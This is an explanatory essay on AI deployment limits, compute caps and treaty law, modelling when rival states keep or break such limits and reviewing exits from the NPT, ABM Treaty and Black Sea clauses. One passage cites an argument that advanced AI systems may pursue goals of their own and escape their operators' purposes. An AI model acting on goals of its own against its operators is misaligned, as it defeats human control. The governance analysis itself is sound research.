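# Whether limits on AI deployment keep binding under rivalry and war

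## What an AI deployment limit is and how such a commitment ends

An AI deployment limit is a rule that prohibits or sets conditions on the release, operation or use of an artificial intelligence (AI) system. Legislatures impose such limits on companies, governments negotiate them with each other, and some AI developers adopt them for their own products. The subject became prominent after 2022, when ChatGPT drew public attention to general-purpose AI systems, which can do many kinds of work, and to the chance that people might misuse them for cyberattacks or weapons, or lose control of them. Keeping a limit usually means giving something up, and the sacrifice is greater if a competitor carries on without one. A limit's durability is how long the parties obey it in substance, which can be much shorter than the time its text stays in force.

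### Bans, conditions and pauses

The simplest limit is a ban on a use. The AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, contains several. Business Today's *EU's AI Act goes live* lists bans on social scoring, predictive policing, and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, among others. The Act also bars police from using live biometric scanning to identify people in public spaces, with narrow exceptions. These bans apply to what someone does with a system, so the same software may remain lawful for other purposes.

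A condition on release lets a developer release a system once it has passed some test. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, reviewed recent treaty proposals and found that many would let evaluations, which are structured tests often aimed at dangerous capabilities such as hacking or help with acquiring weapons, decide whether a developer may deploy a model or continue developing it. Such a condition is only as reliable as the test, and the tests are immature. Rewording the prompts can change the results considerably, and the UK's AI Security Institute, the government body that examines advanced models, has said that evaluations cannot yet certify a system as safe.

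Researchers also disagree about the burden of proof. Scholefield and colleagues report that Righetti wants tests that would persuade policymakers beyond doubt that a model is dangerous, while Miotti and Wasil want developers to supply positive evidence that it is safe. The choice affects how durable a limit is, because it determines whether a developer in a hurry must first show that its model is safe or can release it unless the regulator shows that it is dangerous.

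A pause halts work or use for a time. Scholefield and colleagues themselves propose a treaty under which an international network of AI safety institutes could pause the development of a model whose risks were unacceptable. Every pause needs a rule for how it ends. Cass-Beggs and co-authors, whose plan appears in the same review, would prohibit development above an unacceptable level of risk until adequate safety and control mechanisms are available. Somebody would then have to decide when that condition has been met.

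### Why limits on training count

Limits on training belong here too, although training a model is different from deploying it, because a model can't be deployed until it has been trained. Once trained, it is a set of files that its owner can copy and run at short notice. If a rule restricts only release, a party with a trained model that is tempted to break the rule can do so quickly.

Such a limit is usually a compute cap, a ceiling on the computation used to train a system, measured in FLOP (single arithmetic operations). Scholefield and colleagues say drafters favour this measure because models trained with more computation tend to be more capable, and because computing hardware is a physical resource from a concentrated supply chain, so outsiders can detect it, count it and withhold it. However, the link between computation and capability is an observed regularity, and some researchers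 think it is too loose for computation to be the only measure of risk.

A compute threshold can trigger duties without prohibiting larger models. The EU's AI Act classes models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP as posing systemic risk and attaches duties to them, and President Biden's executive order of 2023 required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶. The proposals for international agreements that Scholefield and colleagues collected mostly start lower: Miotti and Wasil at 10²¹, Trager and co-authors at 10²⁴, and the campaign group PauseAI at 10²⁵. A draft treaty by Tolga Bilge does include a cap. It would reserve models above 10²³ FLOP for a joint international laboratory and prohibit any model above 2.5 × 10²⁵. The lowest and highest of these figures differ by a factor of 100,000, so readers can learn very little from the phrase "compute limit" alone.

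### Instruments and their legal force

A treaty is an agreement between states under international law. It has the greatest formal force of the instruments that matter here, but a government can ratify one and take on few precise duties. Framework conventions, which Villalobos and Maas examine in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, begin with broad obligations and leave the states to specify them in later protocols.

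In a political declaration, governments state an intention but accept no legal obligation. Villalobos and Maas treat the declarations from the Bletchley and Seoul AI safety summits as soft law of this sort, along with the principles the G7 issued through its Hiroshima process.

Companies also make promises, and in a joint industry pledge several of them endorse the same text. Leading developers did this at the Seoul summit, where they accepted what *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties* (McBride and Thierer, 2025) calls "a set of voluntary commitments". A single company's policy is formally even weaker because the company can rewrite it. One example is the Responsible Scaling Policy of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models.

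A company charter, the founding document that sets out a company's purposes and governance, fits badly into this descending order. Like a company policy, it is a private commitment, but company law makes it binding on the firm's directors, and changing it takes a formal procedure, commonly a shareholder vote. Outsiders usually cannot enforce it. Some firms also call a public statement of principles a "charter", but without that legal backing it ranks with any other policy.

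Domestic legislation differs from all of these. The AI Act has full legal force inside the EU, and the EU's own legislature can amend it.

### Two senses of "binding"

A treaty binds a state once it is in force for that state. Signing is usually not enough. The state must also ratify the treaty, which means formally consenting to it, often after a vote in parliament, and enough other states must do the same. The 1968 *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, in which states without nuclear weapons undertake not to acquire them, could enter into force only after Britain, the Soviet Union, the United States and forty other signatories had ratified it, according to the text published by UNODA. A state that has signed but not yet ratified a treaty has a lesser obligation to refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, as the Hungarian business site Portfolio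 explains in *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026).

In everyday speech, a promise is binding if people keep it even when they would rather not. This differs from being legally binding, because a state can violate a treaty that is in force and a company can spend years following a policy that no court would enforce.

McBride and Thierer, who oppose AI safety treaties, argue that legal force does not stop states from breaking agreements under pressure: "when a nation's security or prosperity is threatened, they cheat". They offer no cases in support, and they concede in the same essay that states can monitor nuclear agreements effectively because the components are scarce, expensive or hard to move. They make a better, narrower argument that checking an AI agreement would probably require deep access to models, data and code, which competing states are unlikely to grant.

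Advocates of compute caps answer that hardware is visible from outside. Both sides are partly right because they are talking about different limits. Counting chips might reveal an oversized training run without anyone inspecting the model, but it would not show how an army uses a model it already has.

### Four ways a commitment ends

A party can lawfully leave a commitment by invoking its exit clause, a provision that allows withdrawal, and usually waiting out a notice period. The commitment then ends for that party but may continue among the rest.

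The parties to a commitment can end it by consent, either by changing it or by letting it expire. They can change the text under its amendment rule, which sets the procedure and the share of parties that must agree, or let it lapse under a sunset clause, which ends it on a set date unless they renew it. For a compute cap, agreed change could become routine. Miotti and Wasil would have the parties review the figure at least once a year, and Heim and Koessler, also cited in the review by Scholefield and colleagues, suggest revising it as often as every couple of months. These revisions are meant to lower the cap as algorithms improve and need less computation for the same result, but the parties could presumably use the same procedure to raise it.

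A party can escape a limit without changing its text, either by reinterpreting the rule to exclude its conduct or by rearranging its conduct to fall outside the rule. Compute caps are clearly vulnerable to this because specialists disagree about whether to count only the main training run or also the computation used to improve the model later and to run it. If a cap covered only the main run, a developer could shift its effort to the later stages and still comply with the letter of the rule.

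The remaining possibility is breach, where a party does what the rule forbids. If the breach is open, the other parties know about it at once, and if it is serious enough to count as a material breach, the law of treaties lets them suspend or end the treaty. A secret breach gives the violator a head start, whose size depends on the detection lag, the time before the other parties find out.

Lawful exit and agreed change end the legal duty openly, but when a party evades a limit or secretly breaches it, the agreement still appears on the record as in force. A count of agreements in force will therefore overstate how many limits are being kept. The size of the error is hard to estimate because successful secret breaches leave little evidence.

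### Hard to amend, easy to leave

People who want a limit to last often propose entrenching it, which means making it harder to change than ordinary rules. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) shows what entrenchment does and does not secure.

Under Article VIII, in the text that UNODA publishes, any party may propose an amendment, and the depositary governments must call a conference if a third of the parties request it. Approval requires a majority of all the parties, including every nuclear-weapon state in the treaty and every party on the Board of Governors of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear facilities. The amendment enters into force only after a majority of the parties, again including all of those states, have ratified it. Even then, it applies only to the parties that ratify it, and the others remain under the old text.

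Article X of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets any party withdraw on three months' notice if it judges that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have endangered its supreme interests. Such provisions are called supreme-interests clauses. The departing state must notify the other parties and the UN Security Council and describe the events, but the article gives no one else a vote on whether its reasons are good. *UN Treaty on the Non Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2011) records that North Korea announced its withdrawal in January 2003.

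So a single important state can block any change to the NPT, but no state can stop another from withdrawing. The difficulty of amending the treaty protects its wording but doesn't keep a party from leaving. It may even encourage withdrawal, since a government that cannot get a rule changed has one fewer option inside the treaty.

The treaty had an initial term of 25 years, after which a majority of the parties would decide whether to extend it for a fixed period or indefinitely. On 11 May 1995 they extended it indefinitely, but each party kept the right to withdraw on three months' notice.

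The distinction between withdrawing from a commitment and changing it disappears for a company's own policy, because the company is the only party and can rewrite the text. Making such a policy durable requires giving some other person or body a say over changes, which is why putting it in a charter is attractive.

### Limits between states in late 2026

Very few AI limits between states are legally binding. The Council of Europe's convention on AI needs five ratifications to enter into force, and the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 21 signatories and one ratification, the EU's. In November 2026 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed to spend two years drafting an instrument on autonomous weapons, but left its legal force open, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation*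 (2026). The United States and China agreed in September to hold a dialogue on AI and open a channel for reporting incidents, but the wording quoted in ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) does not prohibit any use of AI. Presidents Trump and Xi came closer to a deployment limit at Shenzhen on 19 November. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterwards that both sides had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). The Chinese state agency Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), reported Xi as saying more loosely that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military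 AI* (2026) notes that neither government has explained how the understanding will work. The AI Act is the clear exception, with enforceable bans that apply across the EU's member states, but it depends on a legislature and enforcement bodies that the United States and China do not share.

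## Why a party keeps or breaks a limit as rivalry grows

The United States and China have no common court to punish either for breaking an AI limit, so each would keep one only while its government expected to do better by keeping it than by breaking it. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, provides an exact way to state that expectation.

### The condition for restraint

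Two rivals have accepted a limit, and in each three-month period they decide whether to obey it. If both obey, each receives a payoff R per period. If one cheats while the other complies, the cheater receives T. If both drop the limit and race openly, each receives P. Usually T is larger than R and R is larger than P, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma. Both prefer joint restraint to a race, but each would gain by cheating alone. A payoff in the next period counts d times as much as the same payoff today, where d is between 0 and 1. Cheating goes undetected for k periods (the detection lag), after which the other side abandons the limit for good.

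Permanent restraint is worth R/(1 − d). A cheater collects T for k periods and P in every period after that, which adds up to [T(1 − dᵏ) + dᵏP]/(1 − d). Restraint pays at least as well when

dᵏ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

The right-hand side is the gain from cheating divided by the drop the cheater suffers once the race begins. The left-hand side shrinks as the lag grows, because a later punishment counts for less.

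If R is 3, P is 1 and the payoff from cheating is 5, the fraction is 0.50. A government that expects discovery after one period will then comply if its d is at least 0.50. If discovery takes four periods, d must be at least 0.84. If the payoff from cheating is 9, these minimums rise to 0.75 and 0.93. With three-month periods, a government with a d of 0.84 values a payoff a year away at half its full value, and one with a d of 0.93 values it at three-quarters.

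Meeting the condition makes restraint possible but does not guarantee it. If each side expects the other to race, each usually does better by racing too, however patient both are.

### What rivalry changes

Rivalry raises T, because a lead in AI is worth more against a state one may have to fight or resist. It also lowers d, which includes the chance that the agreement will still exist in the next period. Suppose a government would normally have a d of 0.95 but comes to believe that each quarter carries a 20 percent risk of a war that would end the agreement. Its d then falls to 0.76. With T at 5, it would still comply if it expected cheating to be discovered within a quarter, but it would cheat if it expected discovery to take a year.

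A treaty's drafters can do little about either of those terms. They can shorten the lag, for instance through inspections or monitoring devices in chips, but they have to pay for it. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a pause in AI development between a leading country and a follower to find how much monitoring would deter a secret advance. In his game, a cheater gets only the race payoff if the other side catches it in time, and keeps the full gain otherwise. The chance of timely discovery needed to deter cheating is the same fraction as above, (T − R)/(T − P). With Gan's example values of R = 2.5, T = 3.2 and P = 1.0, that is 32 percent. As he points out, a government that cheated anyway at that level of monitoring would still succeed 68 percent of the time.

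The time available to respond also shrinks during the pause. Both countries stop research on more capable systems but keep accumulating computing hardware, so a secret program that starts later runs faster. The follower would need 12 months to overtake the leader at the start of the pause, 8.6 months after a year of full compliance, and 5.7 after two years. A shorter window requires more intensive monitoring, and at Gan's assumed cost the two countries no longer find that monitoring worthwhile after month 18.9. Halving the cost extends that to month 31.8, while doubling it prevents the agreement from starting. If the follower had as much computing power as the leader but was still six months behind, it would need only 4.4 months to catch up at the start of the pause.

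Gan calls these inputs illustrative and concedes that no evidence guides the values he gives to survival and strategic control, so the dates are not very reliable. The direction of the effect is more robust. A limit on research that does not restrict hardware growth can become harder to sustain even while everyone obeys it.

### When both sides fear the technology

If T is no greater than R, the right-hand side of the condition is zero or negative, and the limit is self-enforcing at any d and any lag. This could happen if a government feared the system it would be building in secret. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) examines this possibility for superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at nearly all economically relevant work. In its model, two states each choose to pause or race. If the winner raced, there is a 15 percent chance of a catastrophe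 that harms both. The model expresses that harm as a multiple of the value of winning safely.

For evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all contest, with little uncertainty about the technology, their formulas imply that each state prefers to pause if the other does, provided it rates the harm from a catastrophe above about 1.6. To pause while the other races, it must rate that harm above about 8.9. Between those figures, a mutual pause and a mutual race are both stable, and the outcome depends on what each state expects the other to do. If winning brings only 70 percent of the full advantage, the thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 5.9. When one state is clearly ahead, it may prefer to pause whatever the other does, while the state behind sees a chance to overtake it.

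The model leaves out some of what makes a real moratorium hard. The states choose only once, and a state that pauses can still win, so the model's "pause" resembles slow, careful development more than a halt. Roussel and colleagues argue that fear of losing control of AI is rising, but they rely largely on open letters, American polls and the founding of safety institutes. That evidence doesn't show how much strategic advantage the United States or China would give up.

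Fear can also weaken the threat that enforces a limit. Deterrence works only if the victim of cheating would rather resume the race than keep pausing while its rival advances. Gan tested this by replacing the mild risks in his main example with those of his underlying scenario, in which an immediate race carries an 80 percent chance of catastrophe and a 36-month pause, if kept, carries 2.3 percent. The leader would then prefer to keep waiting even after it caught the follower cheating, and no amount of monitoring could deter a follower that knew this. The threat becomes credible only after 6.1 months of safety research have made a race less dangerous. Shared fear supports a limit, but if only one side is afraid, the other can exploit its caution.

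### Leaving openly or cheating in secret

A government that wants to escape a limit can give notice and wait, or it can start the forbidden work at once and hide it. The figures here are illustrative, in arbitrary units, and don't describe any actual treaty. Suppose an immediate start would give a state a lead worth 24, and each month of delay reduces that value by 2. A secret program has a 40 percent chance of discovery, and discovery brings a penalty of 20, so the expected penalty is 8.

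With three months' notice, the period in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, a state that withdraws openly forgoes 6 of a possible 24 and keeps 18. Cheating would leave it with 16, so it withdraws. With twelve months' notice, withdrawing openly would forgo all 24, so the same state cheats. It cheats whenever the notice period is longer than four months, the point at which the lead forgone during that period equals the probability of detection multiplied by the penalty.

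Better detection alone would not solve this, because even if discovery were certain, a penalty of 20 would leave the state with a gain of 4. If the other parties raised the chance of discovery to 80 percent and the penalty to 35, the expected penalty would be 28, and the state would gain nothing by cheating or by withdrawing openly. A longer notice period can therefore help only if monitoring and penalties are strong enough to make cheating unprofitable. Otherwise the state would cheat instead of withdrawing openly, and the other parties would lose the warning that open withdrawal gives them.

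The example overstates the gain from cheating, because a hidden program is probably smaller and slower than an open one. If concealment halved the lead, cheating would yield 4 and the switch would come at ten months. The example also overstates the gain from withdrawing openly, because the notice alerts the rival, which can prepare before the departing state may lawfully begin.

### What good compliance records show

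Some scholars of international law think this account exaggerates the role of punishment. In *On Compliance*, Chayes and Chayes (1993) assume that states tend to keep their treaties. Officials have limited time, so they follow an established rule unless they see convincing evidence that circumstances have changed. Anyone in a bureaucracy who proposes an outright violation has a lot of persuading to do. States also negotiate treaties to suit their interests, and may revise their view of those interests as they negotiate. Chayes and Chayes often attribute violations to causes such as vague wording or a lack of administrative capacity, rather than a calculated decision to cheat. They regard sanctions as costly, hard to organize and of doubtful effect.

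They acknowledge that their starting point is an assumption, since nobody can verify the general level of compliance empirically. They add that the opposing view, that states break treaties whenever it suits them, is equally an assumption.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, accept that states usually comply with treaties and do so with little enforcement, but argue that this may be because governments choose to sign treaties that require little change. They compare this to a school orchestra that rehearses less but makes no more mistakes because it has switched to easier music. They argue that the important measure is a treaty's depth, meaning how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it.

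They show the effect of depth with a model of two countries that would each set tariffs at 100 percent without a treaty, and that value the next period 0.95 times as much as the current one. If one country cheats, the other suspends the agreement. The threat of a two-period suspension is enough to sustain a 5 percent tariff cut. Deeper cuts require longer suspensions, and even the threat of a permanent one can't sustain a cut of more than about 37 percent.

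Arms control offers some evidence that states keep limits that require little change. SALT II, the US-Soviet agreement of 1979 on strategic weapons, allowed the number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 percent, so complying was easy. Oil pollution at sea is a better test because the rules became stricter. Until 1978, tankers discharged between three and thirty times the legal limit. Governments then required special ballast tanks, and ports could turn away or detain a ship without the right certificate, which cost its operator about $20,000 a day. Compliance became almost perfect. Downs and colleagues also point to deliberate cheating on naval limits between the world wars.

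Downs and colleagues' argument is weakest on arms treaties that were deep but had no enforcement provisions. START, for example, cut strategic warheads by about 40 percent. They reply that these treaties may be shallower than they look, because their depth is judged against a Soviet system that no longer existed. That reply is less convincing for the 1987 US-Soviet treaty on intermediate-range missiles. It also makes their thesis harder to refute.

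Both accounts can hold for different AI limits. A duty to report accidents is easy to meet, and officials may well fulfil it out of routine. The understanding between Trump and Xi on military AI may also be shallow, if neither army planned to leave humans out of the decisions it covers. A compute cap that stopped a government from training a model it badly wanted would be deep, and compliance with lesser duties would be weak evidence that such a cap would last. Rivalry also weakens the argument from routine, because it gives officials evidence that circumstances have changed, which prompts them to reconsider.

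### Promises that shifting power undoes

The calculations so far assume that the parties' relative strength stays constant while they decide. That assumption is doubtful for AI limits, because AI is a source of strength. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asks why states fight when war is costly and some settlement would leave both better off. One of his answers is that states conceal their strength or resolve. The other is a commitment problem, in which both states prefer some deal to war, but one of them will later have reason to break it and cannot bind itself in advance.

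Fearon's main case is a declining state, B, whose rival, A, is growing stronger. In each period they divide a prize worth 1, B gives the next period a weight of 0.9, and war would cost B a total of 1. A's chance of winning a war is 50 percent now. If it will rise to 60 percent in the next period, B gets 4.0 by attacking immediately. If B waits, A will use its new strength to demand more, so B can expect at most 3.7, even if A gives it the whole prize this period. B therefore does better by attacking. If A's chance will rise only to 55 percent, B can expect up to 4.15 by waiting, and peace holds. Powell (2006) finds the same mechanism, a large and rapid shift in power, behind all of the commitment problems that Fearon describes.

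B attacks to avoid the settlement it would later have to accept, though neither state in this example misjudges the other or wants war for its own sake. Fearon cites German and Austrian fears of Russia's growing army before 1914. He argues that a Russian promise of restraint in the Balkans would have been worthless because Austria could not have held a stronger Russia to it. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies this reasoning to the period before one state develops superintelligence and finds a significant risk of pre-emptive war.

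The same analysis suggests that a rising state can avoid an attack by limiting the sources of its new strength. A verified compute cap would do this by restraining the growth of AI capability. A promise not to use a superior AI system against a rival has the same defect as the Russian promise, because it only has to be kept once the state that made it is strong enough to ignore it.

Fearon also describes a case in which repetition doesn't help. Two gunslingers each prefer peace to a duel, but each would most like to shoot the other in the back. The victim of a successful ambush can't retaliate, so the prospect of future dealings deters neither of them. In the repeated game, the cheater would receive T forever, so restraint requires R to be at least T, however high d is. Fearon doubts that the pure form of this problem explains many wars. He notes that even in July 1914, leaders did not reason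 that one side would always want to strike first.

### Whether an AI lead would be decisive

AI rivals would resemble the gunslingers if a lead let its holder prevent any later response. The usual term for a lead that its holder can maintain indefinitely and turn into lasting dominance is a decisive strategic advantage. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) collects arguments that a lead in AI would provide one. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks it plausible that a lead of a few months could be decisive if AI rapidly accelerated its own development, because AI might go from roughly human-level to far superhuman in that time. He expects the resulting military advantage to hold even against nuclear deterrents.

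Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) also take the prospect seriously in *Superintelligence Strategy*, but they think rivals could fairly easily sabotage a threatening project by cyberattack or by striking its data centers. If so, a state that seemed close to winning would provoke an attack, and cheating would be less worthwhile than the size of the prize suggests.

Katzke and Futerman (2025) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that superintelligence would give a state a decisive military advantage only if it undermined a nuclear power's ability to threaten retaliation credibly. If AI spread gradually through economies, as the technologies of the Industrial Revolution did, the leading state would not necessarily gain such an advantage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, add that a very advanced system might overwhelm a rival equipped with today's AI but fail against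 one only slightly behind. Military strength may also continue to depend on large numbers of weapons such as drones, which a software lead doesn't supply by itself. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) argues that advanced systems will probably have goals of their own, so a state might be unable to use them for its purposes at all.

In Gan's simulation, a follower that cheats from the start of the 36-month pause overtakes the paused leader. Once ahead, the follower has nobody to learn from, and its own research is slow. The leader restarts on schedule and is still the first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, in month 39.6. In this scenario, cheating decides the outcome only if the follower can do something important with its temporary lead.

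No one has observed a contest of this kind, so each of these positions is a forecast. A decisive lead would require very fast progress, rivals who fail to copy or sabotage the work, and a new system that can defeat nuclear forces. A valuable but temporary lead requires less, so it seems more likely. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) rates agreements higher the less they raise the first defector's chance of winning, and it favors verification because verification makes a large lead harder to build.

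Even a modest chance of a decisive lead can undo restraint. In the earlier example, where R = 3, P = 1, T = 5 and cheating is discovered after four periods, a government complies only if its d is at least 0.84. If it sees a 20 percent chance that its lead will be permanent by the time it is discovered, the minimum rises to 0.89. At 50 percent, no d below 1 is high enough. If T is 9 instead of 5, the same is true at 25 percent.

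## Leaving a treaty lawfully, from the Black Sea clauses to New START

International law gives a government several ways out of a treaty limit it no longer wants to keep. The general rules are in the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, which governments adopted in 1969. The United States signed the Convention but never ratified it, and the Convention does not cover treaties concluded before it entered into force in 1980. Governments nevertheless treat much of it as a statement of customary law, the unwritten rules that bind states generally. Helfer (2012), in *Terminating Treaties*, calls it an open question whether the exit rules are customary law, though he cites one scholar who insists that they are.

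### Exit by the text or by consent

Under Article 54, a party may withdraw in the way the treaty provides, or at any time if all the parties agree. Helfer explains that a state that ignores the treaty's conditions remains a party and may be in breach if it stops performing its duties. A state also cannot normally withdraw from a single clause, because under Article 44 a withdrawal applies to the whole treaty unless the parties have agreed otherwise. A government that objected only to the compute cap in a broad AI treaty would have to give up the treaty's other benefits to escape the cap.

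Some treaties have no exit clause. Under Article 56 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a party may withdraw from such a treaty only if the parties evidently meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw. The withdrawing party must give at least twelve months' notice.

This wording is a compromise. The International Law Commission, the UN body of jurists that drafted the Convention, split over which treaties a state could leave when the text didn't expressly permit it. In 1957 Gerald Fitzmaurice proposed treating such treaties as permanent unless all the parties agreed to end them, with exceptions that included alliances and trade agreements. Humphrey Waldock preferred to sort treaties by subject. He thought a state could leave an alliance or an ordinary commercial treaty, but he grouped disarmament treaties with peace treaties and boundary settlements,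 which he thought should continue indefinitely. The Convention contains neither scheme, so lawyers still argue over what the parties intended and the nature of each treaty. A ban on AI weapons would probably count as disarmament under Waldock's scheme, but a cap on commercial training runs is harder to classify.

North Korea tried in 1997 to leave the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which has no exit clause. According to Helfer, the UN Human Rights Committee concluded that the omission was deliberate, because other human rights treaties of the period provided for withdrawal. The UN Secretary-General also rejected the withdrawal because every other party would have to consent, and Denmark announced that it did not. North Korea submitted its overdue report under the covenant in 2000. Submitting the report was a small burden, so the episode is weak evidence of how a state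 would behave if a treaty without an exit clause stopped it from building something it badly wanted.

### Breach and changed circumstances

A state can also end or suspend its duties because another party has broken the treaty. Article 60 requires a material breach, which means repudiating the treaty without legal grounds or violating a provision essential to its object or purpose. If the treaty is between two states, the injured state may then terminate or suspend it.

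States have narrower options for responding to a breach when a treaty has more parties. The other parties can terminate it by unanimous agreement. A state that the breach specially affects may suspend the treaty between itself and the violator. Any other party may suspend its own duties only if one state's breach radically changes the position of every party. A multilateral compute cap would probably meet that test, since one country's oversized training run could endanger all the others. A single serious breach could then let all the others suspend their duties.

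A fundamental change of circumstances, the ground in Article 62, is much harder to establish. The parties must not have foreseen the change, the earlier circumstances must have been an essential basis of their consent, and the change must radically transform the extent of the duties they still have to perform. A state cannot rely on a change caused by its own breach. In 1997 the International Court of Justice rejected Hungary's argument that political upheaval and new environmental knowledge, among other things, had released it from a 1977 treaty with Czechoslovakia on dams along the Danube.

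Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, thinks a country outside an AI agreement might trigger Article 62 if it gained a realistic chance of building more advanced AI than the members. That argument looks weak, because negotiators would almost certainly foresee the danger, as Finke himself does, and a new competitor would make the limit harder to keep without changing what it required.

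A state that relies on breach or changed circumstances must also follow the procedure in Article 65. It must notify the other parties of the measure it proposes and its reasons, then wait at least three months unless the case is especially urgent. It may go ahead if nobody objects. Otherwise, the parties must seek a settlement, and after twelve months without one, any of them can start conciliation, which ends in a non-binding report. A victim of cheating that followed this timetable could wait more than a year. In Gan's model of an AI pause, a cheating follower needs at most twelve months to overtake the leader, so the victim would almost certainly claim urgency and act at once.

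Waiting also carries a legal risk. Under Article 45, a state that knows of a breach but acts as if the treaty were operating normally may lose the right to invoke the breach.

### Who judges a supreme-interests clause

Arms control treaties usually make leaving easier through a supreme-interests clause like the one in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited US and Soviet defences against long-range missiles, had a similarly worded clause.

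As Helfer points out, arms control treaties are unusual in requiring a state to explain its withdrawal, but they generally let that state judge whether the facts justify leaving. Other parties can call the explanation dishonest and argue that it breaches the general duty to perform treaties in good faith, but usually no court has the power to hear that argument. The requirement therefore makes withdrawal embarrassing at most, which may matter little to a government under severe pressure.

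States accept such clauses partly because the alternative may be no treaty. *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement* (2020) sets out the usual theory that a right to leave works as insurance, because a state can join knowing it will not be trapped if others quit or conditions change. A long notice period protects the remaining members from a sudden, opportunistic exit.

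All the treaty's duties continue during the notice period, so a state cannot lawfully announce its exit one day and do the forbidden thing the next. If it breaks those duties, it remains responsible even after it has left. The notice period also gives the other parties time to negotiate or prepare, and Article 68 lets the departing state revoke its notice before it takes effect.

Such a delay kept the United States in the Paris climate agreement for most of President Trump's first term. Trump announced on 1 June 2017 that the country would leave, but the agreement barred withdrawal for its first three years and then required at least twelve months' notice (Huikuri 2023). The exit took effect in November 2020, 41 months after the announcement, and the United States soon rejoined under President Biden. The delay did not stop Trump's administration from dismantling domestic climate policies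 in the meantime.

### How common exit is

Koremenos and Nau (2010), in *Exit, No Exit*, found exit clauses in 60 percent of a random sample of 142 agreements. Almost all the human rights treaties had one, but more than half of the security agreements did not. An older survey of treaties registered between 1967 and 1971 found exit clauses in nearly 90 percent. Helfer cautions that most treaties in the newer sample have only two parties, which may have affected the result.

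Where a clause requires notice, the period is most often six or twelve months. Finke calculates from Koremenos and Nau's data on 86 agreements that a four-month period would stand at the 28th percentile. The three months in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty are therefore short by general standards, even though the treaty deals with one of the gravest subjects in international law. (Finke's appendix wrongly gives that treaty six months.)

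Helfer also reports that between 1945 and 2004, states withdrew 1,546 times from the 5,416 multilateral agreements registered with the UN. The withdrawals came from 191 treaties, or 3.5 percent of the total, an average of about eight each. The withdrawal rate had stayed constant or fallen slightly over fifty years. He concludes that withdrawal is infrequent but a regular part of treaty practice.

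These figures are weak evidence that limits hold under rivalry. They cover treaties on every subject, not just arms control, and the count of withdrawals leaves out bilateral treaties such as the ABM Treaty. Many agreements also require so little that members have no reason to leave, as Downs and colleagues would expect.

States sometimes leave in order to bargain. The United States quit the International Labour Organization and UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, in the 1970s and 1980s, used its absence to press for changes, and later rejoined both. A threat to abandon an AI limit could likewise be an attempt to renegotiate it.

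### The Black Sea clauses

The main historical cases differ in how the departing state got out, which mattered more than the length of the notice period.

| Limit | Term | Notice required | Route out | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black Sea clauses, 1856 | No end date | No exit clause | Russia repudiated them in 1870, then obtained consent | The powers abolished them in 1871 |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | 25 years, then indefinite from 1995 | 3 months | North Korea invoked the supreme-interests clause in 1993 and 2003 | North Korea tested a nuclear device in 2006; many parties do not accept its exit |
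| ABM Treaty, 1972 | Unlimited | 6 months | The United States invoked the supreme-interests clause in 2001 | The treaty ended in 2002; the United States built missile defences |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, 1987 | Unlimited | 6 months | The United States alleged a breach, suspended its duties and withdrew in 2019 | Russia dropped its own promise of restraint in 2025 |
| New START, 2010 | 10 years, extended by 5 | 3 months | Russia suspended it in 2023; it expired in 2026 | No agreed limit on either arsenal |

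The Treaty of Paris ended the Crimean War in March 1856, after an alliance led by Britain and France had defeated Russia. The treaty closed the Black Sea to warships and barred Russia and the Ottoman Empire from keeping naval arsenals on its shores. A side agreement allowed each six steamships of up to 800 tons and four smaller vessels. The limit had no exit clause, and under Article XIV nobody could cancel or change the side agreement without the consent of the signatory powers.

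By the autumn of 1870, Prussia had beaten France's main armies and was besieging Paris. On 31 October the Russian foreign minister, Alexander Gorchakov, told the other signatories that the tsar no longer considered himself bound by the Black Sea clauses. He argued that others had already departed from the 1856 settlement, notably when Moldavia and Wallachia united to form Romania, and that ironclad warships had made the arrangement more dangerous for Russia. In modern terms, he was alleging a breach and a fundamental change of circumstances. The British foreign secretary, Lord Granville, replied that no state could release itself from a treaty on its own.

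The powers met in London and declared on 17 January 1871, with Russia's agreement, that no state may free itself from a treaty or modify it without the consent of the others. On 13 March they gave that consent and abolished the clauses. Russia was lawfully released less than five months after it openly repudiated them, a shorter time than the ABM Treaty's notice period.

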